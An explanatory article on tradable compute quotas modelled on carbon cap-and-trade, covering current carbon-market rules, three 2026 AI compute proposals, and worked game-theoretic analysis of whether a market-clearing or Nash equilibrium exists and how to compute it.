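# Tradable compute quotas on the cap-and-trade model: whether a Nash equilibrium among a few AI developers exists and can be computed

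## What are cap-and-trade, offset credits and a Nash equilibrium?

Under cap-and-trade, a government limits the total quantity of some activity, usually pollution, and issues tradable rights that add up to that limit. The limit is the cap, and each right is an allowance. Firms then trade allowances to settle who uses them. The European Union's system, which began in 2005, is the oldest one for greenhouse gases still in force. Several proposals from 2026 would apply cap-and-trade to compute, the computation that companies use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), chip-hours or electrical power.

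Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that AI developers now compete by scale, which prices out academics and smaller companies and increases electricity use. They argue that tradable allowances would reward developers who get the same results with less compute. Compute also resembles carbon, at least at first sight, because it comes in countable units and a regulator can limit the total without knowing which company can most easily use less.

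### One allowance through a compliance year

An EU allowance gives its holder the right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. The regulator sets the number of allowances in advance. For power stations and factories, the 2026 cap is 1,185 million tonnes, according to *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, a factsheet from the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum of governments that run carbon markets. The cap falls every year on a published schedule.

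Firms get allowances by auction or for free. Up to 57% of the cap is auctioned, in daily sealed-bid sales where every winner pays the same price. The EU gives free allowances mainly to industries that might otherwise move production abroad. López Hernández (2026) explains the usual formula in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*. Officials take the average emissions per tonne of product among the cleanest 10% of plants and multiply that benchmark by each plant's output. If the benchmark is 2 tonnes and a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of product, it receives 2,000 allowances regardless of its own emissions. If it emits 2,600 tonnes, it has to get another 600 allowances. An older method, grandfathering, gives each firm allowances for a fraction of its past emissions.

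Free allocations based on benchmarks alone could add up to more than the cap allows. The EU therefore scales them all down by the same proportion when they exceed the allowances not set aside for auction. In 2020, plants received 78.01% of their preliminary allocation.

Suppose a cement works holds our allowance and could cut its emissions by a tonne for €50. The average auction price in 2025 was €73.43, so the works would make money by cutting the tonne and selling the allowance. A refinery that would have to spend €95 to cut a tonne would save money by buying it. Most of the economic case for letting firms trade is that both gain and the cut happens where it costs least, while total emissions stay the same.

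An accredited verifier must check the refinery's emissions report for the year by the end of the following March. By the end of September, the refinery must surrender one allowance for every tonne emitted. If it falls short, it pays €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and the authorities publish its name. Under *Article 16 Penalties* of the EU directive, it must still surrender the missing allowances the next year. If the fine settled the debt, no firm would pay much more than the fine for an allowance, and the cap would stop limiting emissions once allowances reached about that price.

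In California's own system, a firm that misses the deadline must surrender the missing allowances plus three more for each, according to ICAP's *USA* factsheet on the program. But the state also has a price ceiling, roughly $95 in 2025, at which the regulator could sell unlimited permits, so the cap is a fixed total only below that price. Prices have never come close to the ceiling, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, LAO (2025).

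A firm with an allowance to spare can keep it for a later year, which is called banking. The EU allows banking but forbids borrowing from future years. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* (2026) reports an official count for 2025 of a little over 1.02 billion allowances in circulation, not far short of a whole year's cap. In the EU's first trading phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments set the caps from estimates and issued too many allowances, and firms could not carry them over into the next phase. As a result, the price fell to zero in 2007 (European Commission, 2026).

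### One offset credit, from baseline to use

An offset credit represents a cut in emissions made outside the cap. California accepts credits from six kinds of project, including forests, livestock manure and the capture of methane from mines. A mine owner who wants credits first needs a baseline, which the California Air Resources Board's *Amendments to the Regulation for the California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* defines as the conditions one could reasonably expect without the money from credits. Only "additional" reductions earn credits, meaning those beyond both the baseline and anything the law already requires. If the mine would have released 10,000 tonnes but releases 3,000, the owner can claim 7,000 credits.

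An independent verifier checks the claim, and the board issues one credit per tonne. A refinery can then buy credits and surrender them in place of allowances, for up to 6% of what it owes on emissions from 2026 onwards. If the state later finds that it issued too many credits, or that someone counted the same reduction twice, it can cancel the credits, and the refinery that used them must replace them.

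An instrument can measure the 3,000 tonnes, but nobody observes the 10,000. An allowance market requires only a measurement of what firms emitted. An offset credit also requires an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project, and the seller earns more if that estimate is high.

How offset credits affect total emissions depends on the program's rules. In California, credits used to come on top of the allowances, so firms under the cap could together emit the cap plus whatever credits they surrendered. Under a 2025 law, LAO explains, the regulator now removes one allowance from the next year's budget for every credit a firm uses. The regulator adopted the matching rules on 29 May 2026, according to ICAP's *California Air Resources Board adopts regulatory updates to the Cap-and-Invest Program* (2026). The EU once accepted more than a billion tonnes of international credits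 but has barred them since 2021. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) proposed a facility that would consider buying some from 2036, to add at most 2% of emissions space.

A pure credit programme doesn't set a cap on total emissions. In the basic form that Bornstein and Bedi describe, every company gets a baseline. Companies that emit less than their baseline earn credits for the difference, and those that emit more must buy credits. Suppose ten companies each have a baseline of 100 tonnes. If all of them comply, they emit at most 1,000 tonnes between them. If two more companies open with the same baseline, the maximum rises to 1,200 tonnes. Under a cap of 1,000 tonnes, the new companies would have had to buy allowances within that total. A credit programme therefore limits each company relative to its baseline, but the total it permits grows with the number of companies.

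Canada's federal system is looser still, because a regulated firm can exceed its emissions limit if it pays a penalty. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets* (Welsh, Grover and Jaimungal, 2026) describes a penalty on each tonne above the limit, set at $50 in 2022 and due to reach $170 in 2030. Firms can use credits to reduce the penalty, or pay it if credits are too expensive.

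### Prices that nobody controls

The theory needs a little notation. Developer i is a company that trains or runs large AI models. It uses an amount of compute x_i, which is worth B_i(x_i) to it after it has paid for chips and electricity. It starts the period with e_i allowances, each good for one unit of compute. The cap is Q, the sum of all the e_i, and an allowance trades at price p. Leaving banking aside, the developer ends up with

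B_i(x_i) − p(x_i − e_i).

When x_i is larger than e_i it is a buyer, and when x_i is smaller it is a seller.

In a price-taking equilibrium, everyone treats the price as fixed and does the best they can at that price, and the market clears, meaning that buyers want exactly as much as is for sale. For example, shoppers at a market stall might be unable to haggle, so each buys as many tomatoes as seem worth the posted price. If the tomatoes run out early at €2 a kilo, some are left over at €4, and demand matches supply at €3, then €3 is the equilibrium price. For allowances, clearing means that the x_i add up to Q. If developers want less than Q even when allowances cost nothing, the price is zero, as it was in Europe in 2007.

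Suppose two developers share a cap of 10 units of compute, and each starts with 5 allowances. One more unit is worth 10 − x_1 to developer 1 and 6 − x_2 to developer 2, where x_1 and x_2 are the units each already uses. At a price of 3, developer 1 wants 7 units and developer 2 wants 3. Their total demand equals the cap, so the market clears. Developer 1 buys two allowances from developer 2, and each company ends up 2 better off than if they hadn't traded.

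A company that makes up half the market may not treat the price as fixed. Suppose developer 2 does but developer 1 does not. If developer 1 buys only 1⅓ allowances, the price falls to 2⅓. It gives up a little compute, pays less for the rest, and ends up about 0.67 better off. The price-taking answer therefore no longer holds once one developer takes account of its own effect on the price. This hardly matters with thousands of factories, but it may matter a great deal with a handful of developers, and the theory then needs another kind of equilibrium.

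### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody gains by changing their own while the others keep theirs. Driving on the right is an everyday case. Given that everyone else does it, no driver wants to switch. In symbols, let s_i be what participant i does, s_−i what all the others do, and u_i the payoff to i. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if, for every participant i and every alternative t_i open to it,

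u_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ u_i(t_i, s_−i).

Driving on the right is a pure strategy, a single definite choice. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) gives rock-paper-scissors as an example. Whatever the two players choose, at least one of them would have preferred a different choice. The game's only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities, here one third for each option. Against an opponent who does that, every choice gives an average payoff of zero, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

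Unlike in both examples, a shared cap makes each player's options depend on what the others do. If two flatmates share an electrical circuit that trips above 3 kilowatts and one runs a 2-kilowatt heater, the other has 1 kilowatt left. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for this situation, in which no player gains by switching to anything that the others' choices still allow. In the common version, which *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) sets out, each player has its own private limits and all players face one shared limit.

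If both flatmates always want more power, any split that uses up the 3 kilowatts is an equilibrium, whether the colder flatmate gets 2 kilowatts or 1. This shows up in the Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much a participant would gain if a limit loosened slightly. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) assigns every player its own multiplier on the shared limit, and these can differ. Adding trade to the cap would make them equal if developers are price-takers, because each developer that uses any compute would keep using more until one more unit is worth exactly p.

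The definition also assumes that participants stay within the shared limit. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) lists an agreement, self-restraint, and outside enforcement such as regulation as the usual ways to ensure this, then sets the problem aside, as most of this literature does. A cap on compute would need inspection because, unlike a fuse, it would not enforce itself.

### Existence, uniqueness and finding the answer

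People often confuse three questions about equilibrium. One is whether an equilibrium exists. Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and choices has one, though it may require mixed strategies. The theorems for markets need further conditions. If an allowance market had no equilibrium, then whatever the developers did, at least one would have a reason to change what it was doing.

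A game can also have more than one Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, which Goldberg also uses, two hunters who cooperate catch a stag worth 8 to each. Either can catch a hare worth 1 alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. In a third equilibrium, each hunter goes for the stag with probability one eighth and gets 1 on average, the same as from hunting hares. If a quota market had several equilibria, a regulator could know Q and every developer's B_i and still be unable to predict the price.

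A Nash equilibrium that must exist can in principle be found, but the search may take too long to be practical. Goldberg illustrates the difficulty with a maze that has one entrance. Anyone who walks in must eventually meet a dead end or a fork, because a path that never splits has to stop somewhere. In a maze drawn on paper, that spot is easy to find. But suppose the maze is a grid with 2^n squares on each side, described only by a small program that computes whether there is a wall at a given place. A dead end or fork still exists, and a proposed one can be checked quickly, but even at n = 50 there are far too many squares to search one by one. Finding a Nash equilibrium is a problem of this type, and in general it is one of the hardest in the class that computer scientists call PPAD.

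## Who has proposed tradable compute quotas, and do their models show an equilibrium?

Three proposals from 2026 would have developers trade rights to compute. Bornstein and Bedi published theirs in January. In February, Joel Christoph suggested permits for large training runs in a World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. The third proposal is part of Plan A, the set of policies in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people in every way, until 2040. All three were still proposals in December 2026, and no government appears to run a market of this kind.

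| Proposal | What the cap covers | Who hands out the rights | What developers trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for running models for customers, per year | A governing body, for free | Power allowances |
| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training runs, per period | A regulator, by auction | Permits for risk-weighted compute |
| AI Futures Project | Production of AI chips and robots | Governments that join the deal, by auction | Permits to build |

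These caps hardly overlap. A developer that trained a very large model but never sold access to it would owe nothing under the first scheme and a great deal under the second. It would have paid under the third when someone built the chips.

### Free allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi would cap only inference, the compute a trained model uses to answer queries. They fear that a cap on all compute would damage research, and they expect a cap on inference to have real effects because inference brings in most of the revenue. They estimate that OpenAI's inference takes around 10^27 FLOP a year and that training a single state-of-the-art model takes close to the same amount. The scheme would therefore cover about half the compute of a company that trains one such model a year.

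Only companies above a certain level of FLOP would have to take part. Bornstein and Bedi would hand out the allowances for free, so that companies don't move abroad, using the benchmark formula described earlier with an extra factor, C_i:

A_i = O_i × B × C_i.

Here A_i is company i's allocation, O_i is its output and B is the benchmark (not the value function B_i). The regulator can adjust C_i, for instance by raising it for a company that runs on clean energy or lowering it for one that broke the rules last year. In the AI version, output is the number of FLOP the company uses, and the benchmark is watts per FLOP. Defining output this way gives a company more allowances the more it computes, which causes a problem when the market has to balance.

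### Permits weighted by risk

In Christoph's proposal, a regulator would first use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs count as high-stakes, and would then cap the compute available for them. The number of permits a developer needs would depend on a risk multiplier, informed by independent evaluations. The stronger the developer's safeguards, the lower its multiplier would be. The regulator would enforce the rules with random audits and escalating penalties. Christoph compares the idea to bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier assets.

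The article contains no formal model, but it is easy to supply one. Suppose developer i owes w_i permits for each unit of compute, and permits trade at price p. The developer keeps adding compute until one more unit is worth only as much as the permits it requires:

B_i'(x_i) = w_i p,

where B_i'(x_i) is the value of one more unit. Take the two developers from the earlier example, to whom another unit is worth 10 − x_1 and 6 − x_2, and let them share 10 permits. When both multipliers are 1, the price is 3 and they use 7 and 3 units. Now suppose evaluators halve developer 2's multiplier. The market clears at a price of 2.4, with developer 1 using 7.6 units and developer 2 using 4.8.

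Together they now use 12.4 units of compute with 10 permits. The cap therefore limits risk-weighted compute, and the actual amount of compute changes whenever evaluators revise a score. That may be what Christoph wants, if the multipliers track risk well. But to hold actual compute at 10 in this example, a regulator would have to issue 8 permits. The regulator would need to know what compute is worth to each developer to work that out.

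The reward for safety also depends on the permit price and the developer's size. At a price of 3, a developer that uses 7 units saves 2.1 when it lowers its multiplier by 0.1. A developer a tenth of the size would save a tenth as much, even if the safety work cost the same. If the regulator sets the cap too high, as European governments did in 2005, permits become worthless and developers save nothing by being safer. Christoph acknowledges that regulators issued too many permits in carbon markets, and that developers might split their workloads to stay below the threshold.

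### Auctioned permits to build chips and robots

Under Plan A, governments confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and let the production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. They auction permits to build robots or compute, and companies can trade the permits freely. In the scenario, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that a robot permit would cost on the order of $200,000.

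Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A cap that allowed fourfold growth from the 2024 level would not have constrained anybody so far, so permits would have been worth nothing. High permit prices make sense only if companies become able to build chips and robots much faster than they do now.

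A permit to build also differs from an annual allowance because it covers a machine for its whole life, so its price reflects several years of expected profit. If a robot lasts five years, a $200,000 permit costs $40,000 a year before interest. Buyers have to guess later caps, since a generous cap next year would make this year's permits a bad purchase.

Ordinary phones and laptops would start outside the cap. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026), a defence of Plan A on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, explains that training one frontier model would, by the plan's estimate, take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. If production of consumer hardware seemed on course to roughly double, governments might extend cap-and-trade to consumer chips, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they could not train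 AI. They could also cap the old design and leave the new one unlimited.

The same post gives Plan A's forecast for 2035, which is about ten companies that each have at least a quarter of the leading developer's compute. In a market that small, each company would buy enough permits to notice its own effect on the price.

Governments would pay out the auction revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend", so Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, interpret the permits as a tax on capital (compute and robots) combined with a universal basic income. They expect the two policies to have the same effects on inequality, whether AI automates some essential tasks or all of them. Incomes would become more equal, but the same few people would still own the machines. Growiec et al. see one advantage in permits, which are harder to evade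 than a tax on existing capital because a company has to buy its permit before it builds anything.

This reading assumes that the permit market has settled on a price. A builder who pays p for a permit is in the same position as one who pays a tax of p. But a government that sets a tax chooses the price and lets companies choose the quantity, while a government that issues permits chooses the quantity and relies on the market to produce a price. Growiec and colleagues leave market structure "deliberately underspecified", so they do not examine whether the market would produce one. The $200,000 figure doesn't show that it would either, since it is a forecast within a scenario.

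### Quotas without trade

A month after Plan A, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed rules that the United States could adopt alone, with no trading. In the main version, each developer would spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it must publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check these shares.

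These limits apply to proportions, so a developer that doubles its compute from 100 units to 200 may double its capabilities research from 5 units to 10. The industry's total can therefore grow as fast as companies can buy chips. The AI Futures Project also notes that if an international agreement keeps large amounts of compute away from capabilities work and then collapses, AI could advance very fast. Unlike a cap on using chips, a cap on building them reduces that danger.

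Larsen and Dean (2026), two members of the group, have since developed the idea further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. A developer that used less than 15% could not sell the unused share.

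In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion that limited compute exports to most countries but did not create a market in which one country could sell unused quota to another. The US government has since rescinded the framework.

Fixed quotas give up the gains from trade, which came to 4 between the two developers in the earlier example, but nobody has to find a price. If each developer cares only about its own compute, it does the best it can within its own limit, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. Once developers can trade, there has to be a single price at which the amount of quota some want to buy equals the amount others want to sell.

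### Bornstein and Bedi's theorems

Bornstein and Bedi go furthest towards modelling such a price, so their theorems deserve a close look. They assume that a model's loss, roughly its error, is 1/x^k, where x is the number of FLOP and k is a positive constant. Each FLOP costs a. With no cap, a company chooses x to maximise −x^(−k) − ax. One more FLOP reduces the loss by kx^(−(k+1)), which shrinks as x grows, and the company stops when this equals a. That gives their Theorem 1:

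x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Under cap-and-trade, company i holds allowances for F_i FLOP. It sells y of them at a price b per FLOP, and a negative y means that it buys. It now maximises

−x^(−k) − ax + by, subject to x + y ≤ F_i.

Because b is positive, the company never leaves an allowance idle, so y = F_i − x. Each FLOP it uses costs a in electricity and other running costs, plus the b it could have earned by selling the allowance. Replacing a with a + b in the first formula gives Theorem 2:

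x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

Since a + b is larger than a, the company uses fewer FLOP than before. Bornstein and Bedi call this an equilibrium and conclude that rational companies provably use less compute under cap-and-trade.

The algebra is correct, but the theorem describes one company's best choice at a price the model takes as given, not a market equilibrium. The theorem does not require purchases to match sales, and no other company's behaviour affects this one's payoff.

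If k = 1, a = 0.01, b = 0.01 and each company has allowances for 10 units of compute, then by Theorem 2 each company uses about 7.07 units and sells the other 2.93. With four such companies, all want to sell and none wants to buy, so no sales can take place.

The same gap also undermines Bornstein and Bedi's finding that a company can be better off under the scheme than without it if its allocation is large enough. In their example, the company's payoff rises from −0.2 to about −0.183, but this includes revenue from selling allowances when there is nobody to buy them. Without that revenue, the payoff would fall to about −0.212. In a market that clears, payments between companies cancel out, so their combined payoff is the sum of their −x^(−k) − ax terms. Each company had already maximized its own term before the cap, so the combined payoff falls whenever the cap makes them use less, although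 some companies may still gain by selling allowances. The case for the scheme then has to rest on benefits to other people, such as lower emissions.

### Adding market clearing

The model can be repaired. The calculations from here on extend Bornstein and Bedi's model and do not appear in their paper.

Suppose n identical companies share a total quota of F, whose size does not depend on what they do. The market clears when n times x* equals F, so each company uses F/n. Putting that into Theorem 2 and solving for the price gives

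b = k(n/F)^(k+1) − a,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative.

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, each of four companies would use 10 units if there were no cap. A total quota of 32 reduces each company's use to 8, and the price is (4/32)² − 0.01 = 0.005625. Each company's payoff is then −0.205, slightly worse than the −0.2 it would get without the cap. At a total quota of 40 or more, the price is zero and the scheme has no effect.

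The repaired model has an equilibrium if every company treats the price as fixed. As the price rises from zero, the companies' total demand falls continuously from 40 towards zero, so it equals 32 at exactly one price, which clears the market.

The initial allocation of allowances doesn't affect how much compute each company uses. If two companies start with 11 allowances each and the other two with 5 each, the first two each sell three to the second two. All four companies still use 8 units each, and the price stays the same.

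In the repaired model, permits and a tax also have different effects when the number of companies changes. With four companies, a tax of 0.005625 per unit of compute would have the same effect as the quota. If a fifth company enters, each company still uses 8 units under the tax, so the total rises from 32 to 40. Under the quota, the total stays at 32, so each company uses 6.4 units and the permit price rises to about 0.0144.

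### When using more compute earns more allowances

All of this assumes that F_i is a fixed number. Bornstein and Bedi's allocation rule makes it depend on how much the company computes. If E_i is the power that company i needs per FLOP, its allocation lets it use F_i = A_i/E_i FLOP. Define

φ = BC_i/E_i.

This is the number of FLOP's worth of allowances that the company receives for each FLOP it uses. If current use sets the allocation, then F_i = φx, and the cost of one more FLOP is no longer a + b. It is

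a + b(1 − φ).

A company at the benchmark has φ = 1 and pays *a*, the same as it would without the scheme. A more efficient company has φ above 1 and pays less than *a*, so it uses more compute than it would without the scheme. At the price of 0.005625, a company with φ = 1.25 would use about 10.8 units instead of 10. If φ reached about 2.78, each additional FLOP would earn at least as much as it cost, and the company would want to expand without limit.

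That describes only one company at a fixed price, so the model again needs a market-clearing condition to determine the price. The allowances are also for power, so a company that needs less power per FLOP gives up fewer allowances for each FLOP it uses. If a power allowance costs q, then b is qE_i and differs between companies. The effective cost of a FLOP becomes a + q(E_i − BC_i).

Suppose the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of compute, with every C_i equal to 1. Two companies need 0.8 units of power per unit of compute and two need 1.4, while k = 1 and a = 0.01 as before. The market now clears at q = 0.025. The efficient companies use about 14.1 units of compute each and the inefficient ones about 7.1. Total power falls from 44 to 42.4, but total compute rises from 40 to 42.4. The scheme saves a little electricity by moving work to the efficient companies, but Bornstein and Bedi's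 conclusion that companies use fewer FLOP does not hold in this example.

More generally, if companies share the same a and k, and current use sets their allocations, a market that clears at a positive price cannot reduce total compute. When each company's effective cost is multiplied by its use and the results are added up, the allowance terms cancel because the market clears. This leaves the average of kx^(−k) equal to a times the average of x. Since x^(−k) is convex, its average is at least its value at the average x, so average use must be at least (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), which is what each company used without the scheme.

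There may be no clearing price. If every company needs more power than its allocation covers, all of them have to buy at any price and none can sell. This could easily happen with so few developers. Some carbon markets set the benchmark by the most efficient 10% of producers, which among ten AI developers would be a single company. If every C_i is 1, that company would receive exactly what it needs, with none to sell. The others would all be short and would have to pay the penalty for non-compliance, which would in effect replace the market price. If the benchmark is so generous that companies beat it on average, the price is zero.

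The EU avoids part of this problem by scaling down free allocations when their total is too high. Suppose the four companies are identical again, and a regulator scales their allocations so that they always total 32. Total use then stays at 32, but each company knows it can get a larger share of the allowances by using more compute. If the companies still take the allowance price as given, the effective cost of a FLOP is a + b/4, and the allowance price must rise to 0.0225, four times its previous level, to keep each company at 8 units.

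Basing allocations on past use would delay the reward without removing it. Bornstein and Bedi point to the EU's two-year rolling average. Under such a rule, a company might receive φ/2 in allowances next year and φ/2 the year after for each FLOP it uses this year. If money next year is worth 90% as much as money now, and the allowance price stays steady, those future allowances are worth 0.855φ today. For the company with φ = 1.25, that is about 1.07, still more than the one allowance it has to give up now.

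With a baseline from before anyone knew about the scheme, no company could raise its allocation by computing more, so F_i would be fixed, as Theorem 2 assumes. But this is a form of grandfathering, which Bornstein and Bedi decided against because it does less to encourage investment in efficiency. It would also give nothing to companies founded after the baseline year, which are among those they most want to help.

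## Does an equilibrium exist when no developer can move the price?

An equilibrium exists as long as the regulator fixes allocations in advance and each extra unit of compute is worth no more to a developer than the one before. *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) proves the general result for pollution, and the proof for a single kind of allowance takes less than a page.

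### Montgomery's licences

Montgomery began with a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow had raised. To deal with pollution, a government could in principle create a separate market for each harm, between the person who causes it and the person who suffers it. But each market would have only one buyer and one seller, and neither would have to treat the price as fixed. If polluters instead need licences under a shared limit, they all trade in the same market.

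Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, set out Montgomery's model. Several factories pollute a region, and the air has to meet a standard at several places. Each unit that factory i emits adds d_ij to the pollution at place j. If e_i is what factory i emits and c_i(e_i) is what it spends to keep its emissions that low, the cheapest way to meet the standards is to

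minimise Σ c_i(e_i), subject to Σ d_ij e_i ≤ q_j at every place j,

where q_j is the standard at place j. Montgomery showed that a solution exists and that it is also a price-taking equilibrium in a market for licences. The price of a licence for place j is the Lagrange multiplier on that standard. Officials only have to issue q_j licences for each place. They don't need to know anybody's costs, and the result is the same whoever gets the licences first.

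The drawback is that a factory needs licences for every place its smoke reaches. Montgomery also studied simpler licences to emit, with a rule that no trade could increase pollution anywhere. Under that rule, trading reaches the cheapest outcome only from some initial allocations of licences. Krupnick and colleagues fixed this by allowing any trade that keeps pollution within the standards.

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so one limit is enough and every d_ij equals 1. A cap on raw compute has the same form. Christoph's risk-weighted permits also fit the model, with the risk multiplier w_i in place of d_ij. If regulators wanted to limit two kinds of risk separately, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, developers would need two kinds of permit.

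### A proof for one kind of allowance

A developer that cuts its compute loses some of the value B_i(x_i), so minimising the total cost of a cap is the same as maximising the sum of the B_i(x_i). Suppose each B_i is continuous and concave, meaning that an extra unit is never worth more than the one before. Let V(Q) be the most that the developers' compute could be worth in total if somebody shared out Q units in the best possible way:

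V(Q) = max Σ B_i(x_i), subject to Σ x_i ≤ Q and every x_i ≥ 0.

A best way exists, because a continuous function always has a maximum on a closed and bounded set. Call the amounts x_i*.

V never falls as Q grows, and it is concave. For example, if each developer gets the average of its amounts in the best allocations of 10 and 20 units, the total used is at most 15 units. Because each B_i is concave, this allocation is worth at least the average of V(10) and V(20), so V(15) is also at least that average.

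Since V is concave, some straight line touches it at Q and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let p be the slope of that line. For any amounts x_i at all, including ones that break the cap,

Σ B_i(x_i) ≤ V(Σ x_i) ≤ V(Q) + p(Σ x_i − Q).

It follows that Σ (B_i(x_i) − p x_i) is at most V(Q) − pQ. The amounts x_i* reach this bound because together they are worth V(Q) and use no more than Q units. Each term in the sum depends on only one developer's compute, so each x_i* maximises its own term, B_i(x_i) − p x_i.

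This is also the choice the developer would make in a market with price p. Its e_i allowances add p e_i to its payoff whatever it does, so they don't affect which x_i is best. And because the x_i* reach the maximum exactly, either they add up to Q or p is zero. The market therefore clears, and p is an equilibrium price. If B_i is smooth, every developer that uses any compute has

B_i'(x_i) = p.

Conversely, every price-taking equilibrium gives the largest possible total value. If another division of the cap were worth more, at least one developer would have preferred its share of that division at the going price. This half of the argument doesn't use concavity, so any equilibrium that exists without concavity is still efficient, although there may not be one.

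If each extra unit is worth strictly less than the one before, only one division of the cap is best, so each developer has only one equilibrium amount. The price is also unique if the B_i are smooth, because it must equal B_i'(x_i), but it may not be if they have kinks. Suppose two developers each own chips for 5 units of compute, each unit is worth 10, and neither can use a sixth. With a cap of 10, the market clears at any price from 0 to 10. A regulator that set the cap exactly at the capacity of existing chips might therefore find the price hard to predict.

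### Three developers and 15 allowances

In an example with three developers, B_i(x) = a_i x − x²/2, with a_1 = 10, a_2 = 8 and a_3 = 6. Without a cap, they would use 10, 8 and 6 units, or 24 in total. The regulator sets a cap of 15 and gives each developer 5 allowances.

One more unit is worth a_i − x_i to developer i, so at price p each developer wants a_i − p units. Total demand is 24 − 3p, which equals 15 when p = 3. The developers then use 7, 5 and 3 units. Developer 1 buys two allowances from developer 3, and developer 2 doesn't trade. The extra compute is worth 8 to developer 1, which pays 6 for it. Developer 3 gives up compute worth 4 and receives 6. Developers 1 and 3 each end up 2 better off than without trade.

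An exchange could find this price by bisection, without knowing any of the formulas. The price must be between 0, where developers want 24 units, and 10, where they want none. The exchange could announce the midpoint of this range, ask each developer how much it wants, discard the half of the range that must be wrong, and repeat.

| Price tried | Total demand | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 0 to 5 |
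| 2.5 | 16.5 | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3.75 | 12.75 | 2.5 to 3.75 |
| 3.125 | 14.625 | 2.5 to 3.125 |
| 2.8125 | 15.5625 | 2.8125 to 3.125 |

After ten steps the range is 0.01 wide. With a thousand developers, the exchange would add up more numbers at each step but would need no more steps to narrow the range to that width. Bisection works here because total demand never rises when the price rises.

If the regulator gave all 15 allowances to developer 3, the price would still be 3 and the developers would still use 7, 5 and 3 units. But developer 1 would now pay 21 for allowances and developer 2 would pay 15, and developer 3's payoff would rise from 19.5 to 49.5. This assumes every developer can afford the allowances it needs. A start-up with no allowances and no credit might have to use less compute than the formula gives.

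Customers may also pay far more than the cap costs the industry. Carmona, Fehr and colleagues, in *Market Design for Emission Trading Schemes*, illustrate this with power companies that must supply one megawatt-hour in each period. Coal power costs $1 and emits two tonnes, while gas power costs $2 and emits one. Suppose there are ten periods, nine free allowances and a penalty of $10 a tonne. The companies switch to gas but are still one tonne short, so an allowance is worth $10 and electricity sells for $12. Customers pay $120 instead of $10. After spending $20 on fuel and $10 on the penalty, the companies keep $90 in profit from allowances they got for free. In a simulation of Japan's electricity market, Fehr (2009), in *Market design for emission trading schemes*, found that the extra cost to consumers could be eight times the cost of reducing emissions. AI developers with free allowances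 could likewise charge customers for them.

### When nobody knows how much compute they will need

In the example, the developers know their needs exactly, but in practice a product might become popular in November and use more compute than its developer planned. *Optimal Stochastic Control and Carbon Price Formation* (Carmona, Fehr and Hinz, 2009) showed that a market with this kind of uncertainty still reduces to a single optimisation problem. For a similar model, in which a planner minimises the expected cost of production plus penalties, Carmona and colleagues give full proofs that the planner's problem has a solution, that an equilibrium exists and that the allowance price is unique.

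Suppose a company pays a penalty π for each missing allowance and can't carry allowances over to the next period. On the compliance date, if the industry as a whole is short, one more allowance saves somebody π, so that is its price. If there are allowances left over, the price is zero. Before that date, a company that doesn't mind risk will pay what it expects an allowance to be worth at the end, so

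price = π × (probability of a shortage).

The price can therefore never be higher than the penalty. *Nash Equilibria in Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets* (Welsh and Jaimungal, 2024) explains that if the price were higher just before the deadline, a firm would do better to sell its credits and pay the penalty.

Suppose the three developers have to plan their compute before they know how much extra their customers will need. The total extra is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 6 units, and the penalty is 8. If the developers plan to use X units in total, the probability of exceeding the cap of 15 is (X − 9)/6. In equilibrium, the price p equals the penalty times this probability, and X equals the 24 − 3p units the developers plan to use at that price. Both conditions hold when p = 4 and X = 12, which makes the probability of a shortage one half. A penalty of 20 would reduce that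 probability to about 23% and raise the price only to about 4.55.

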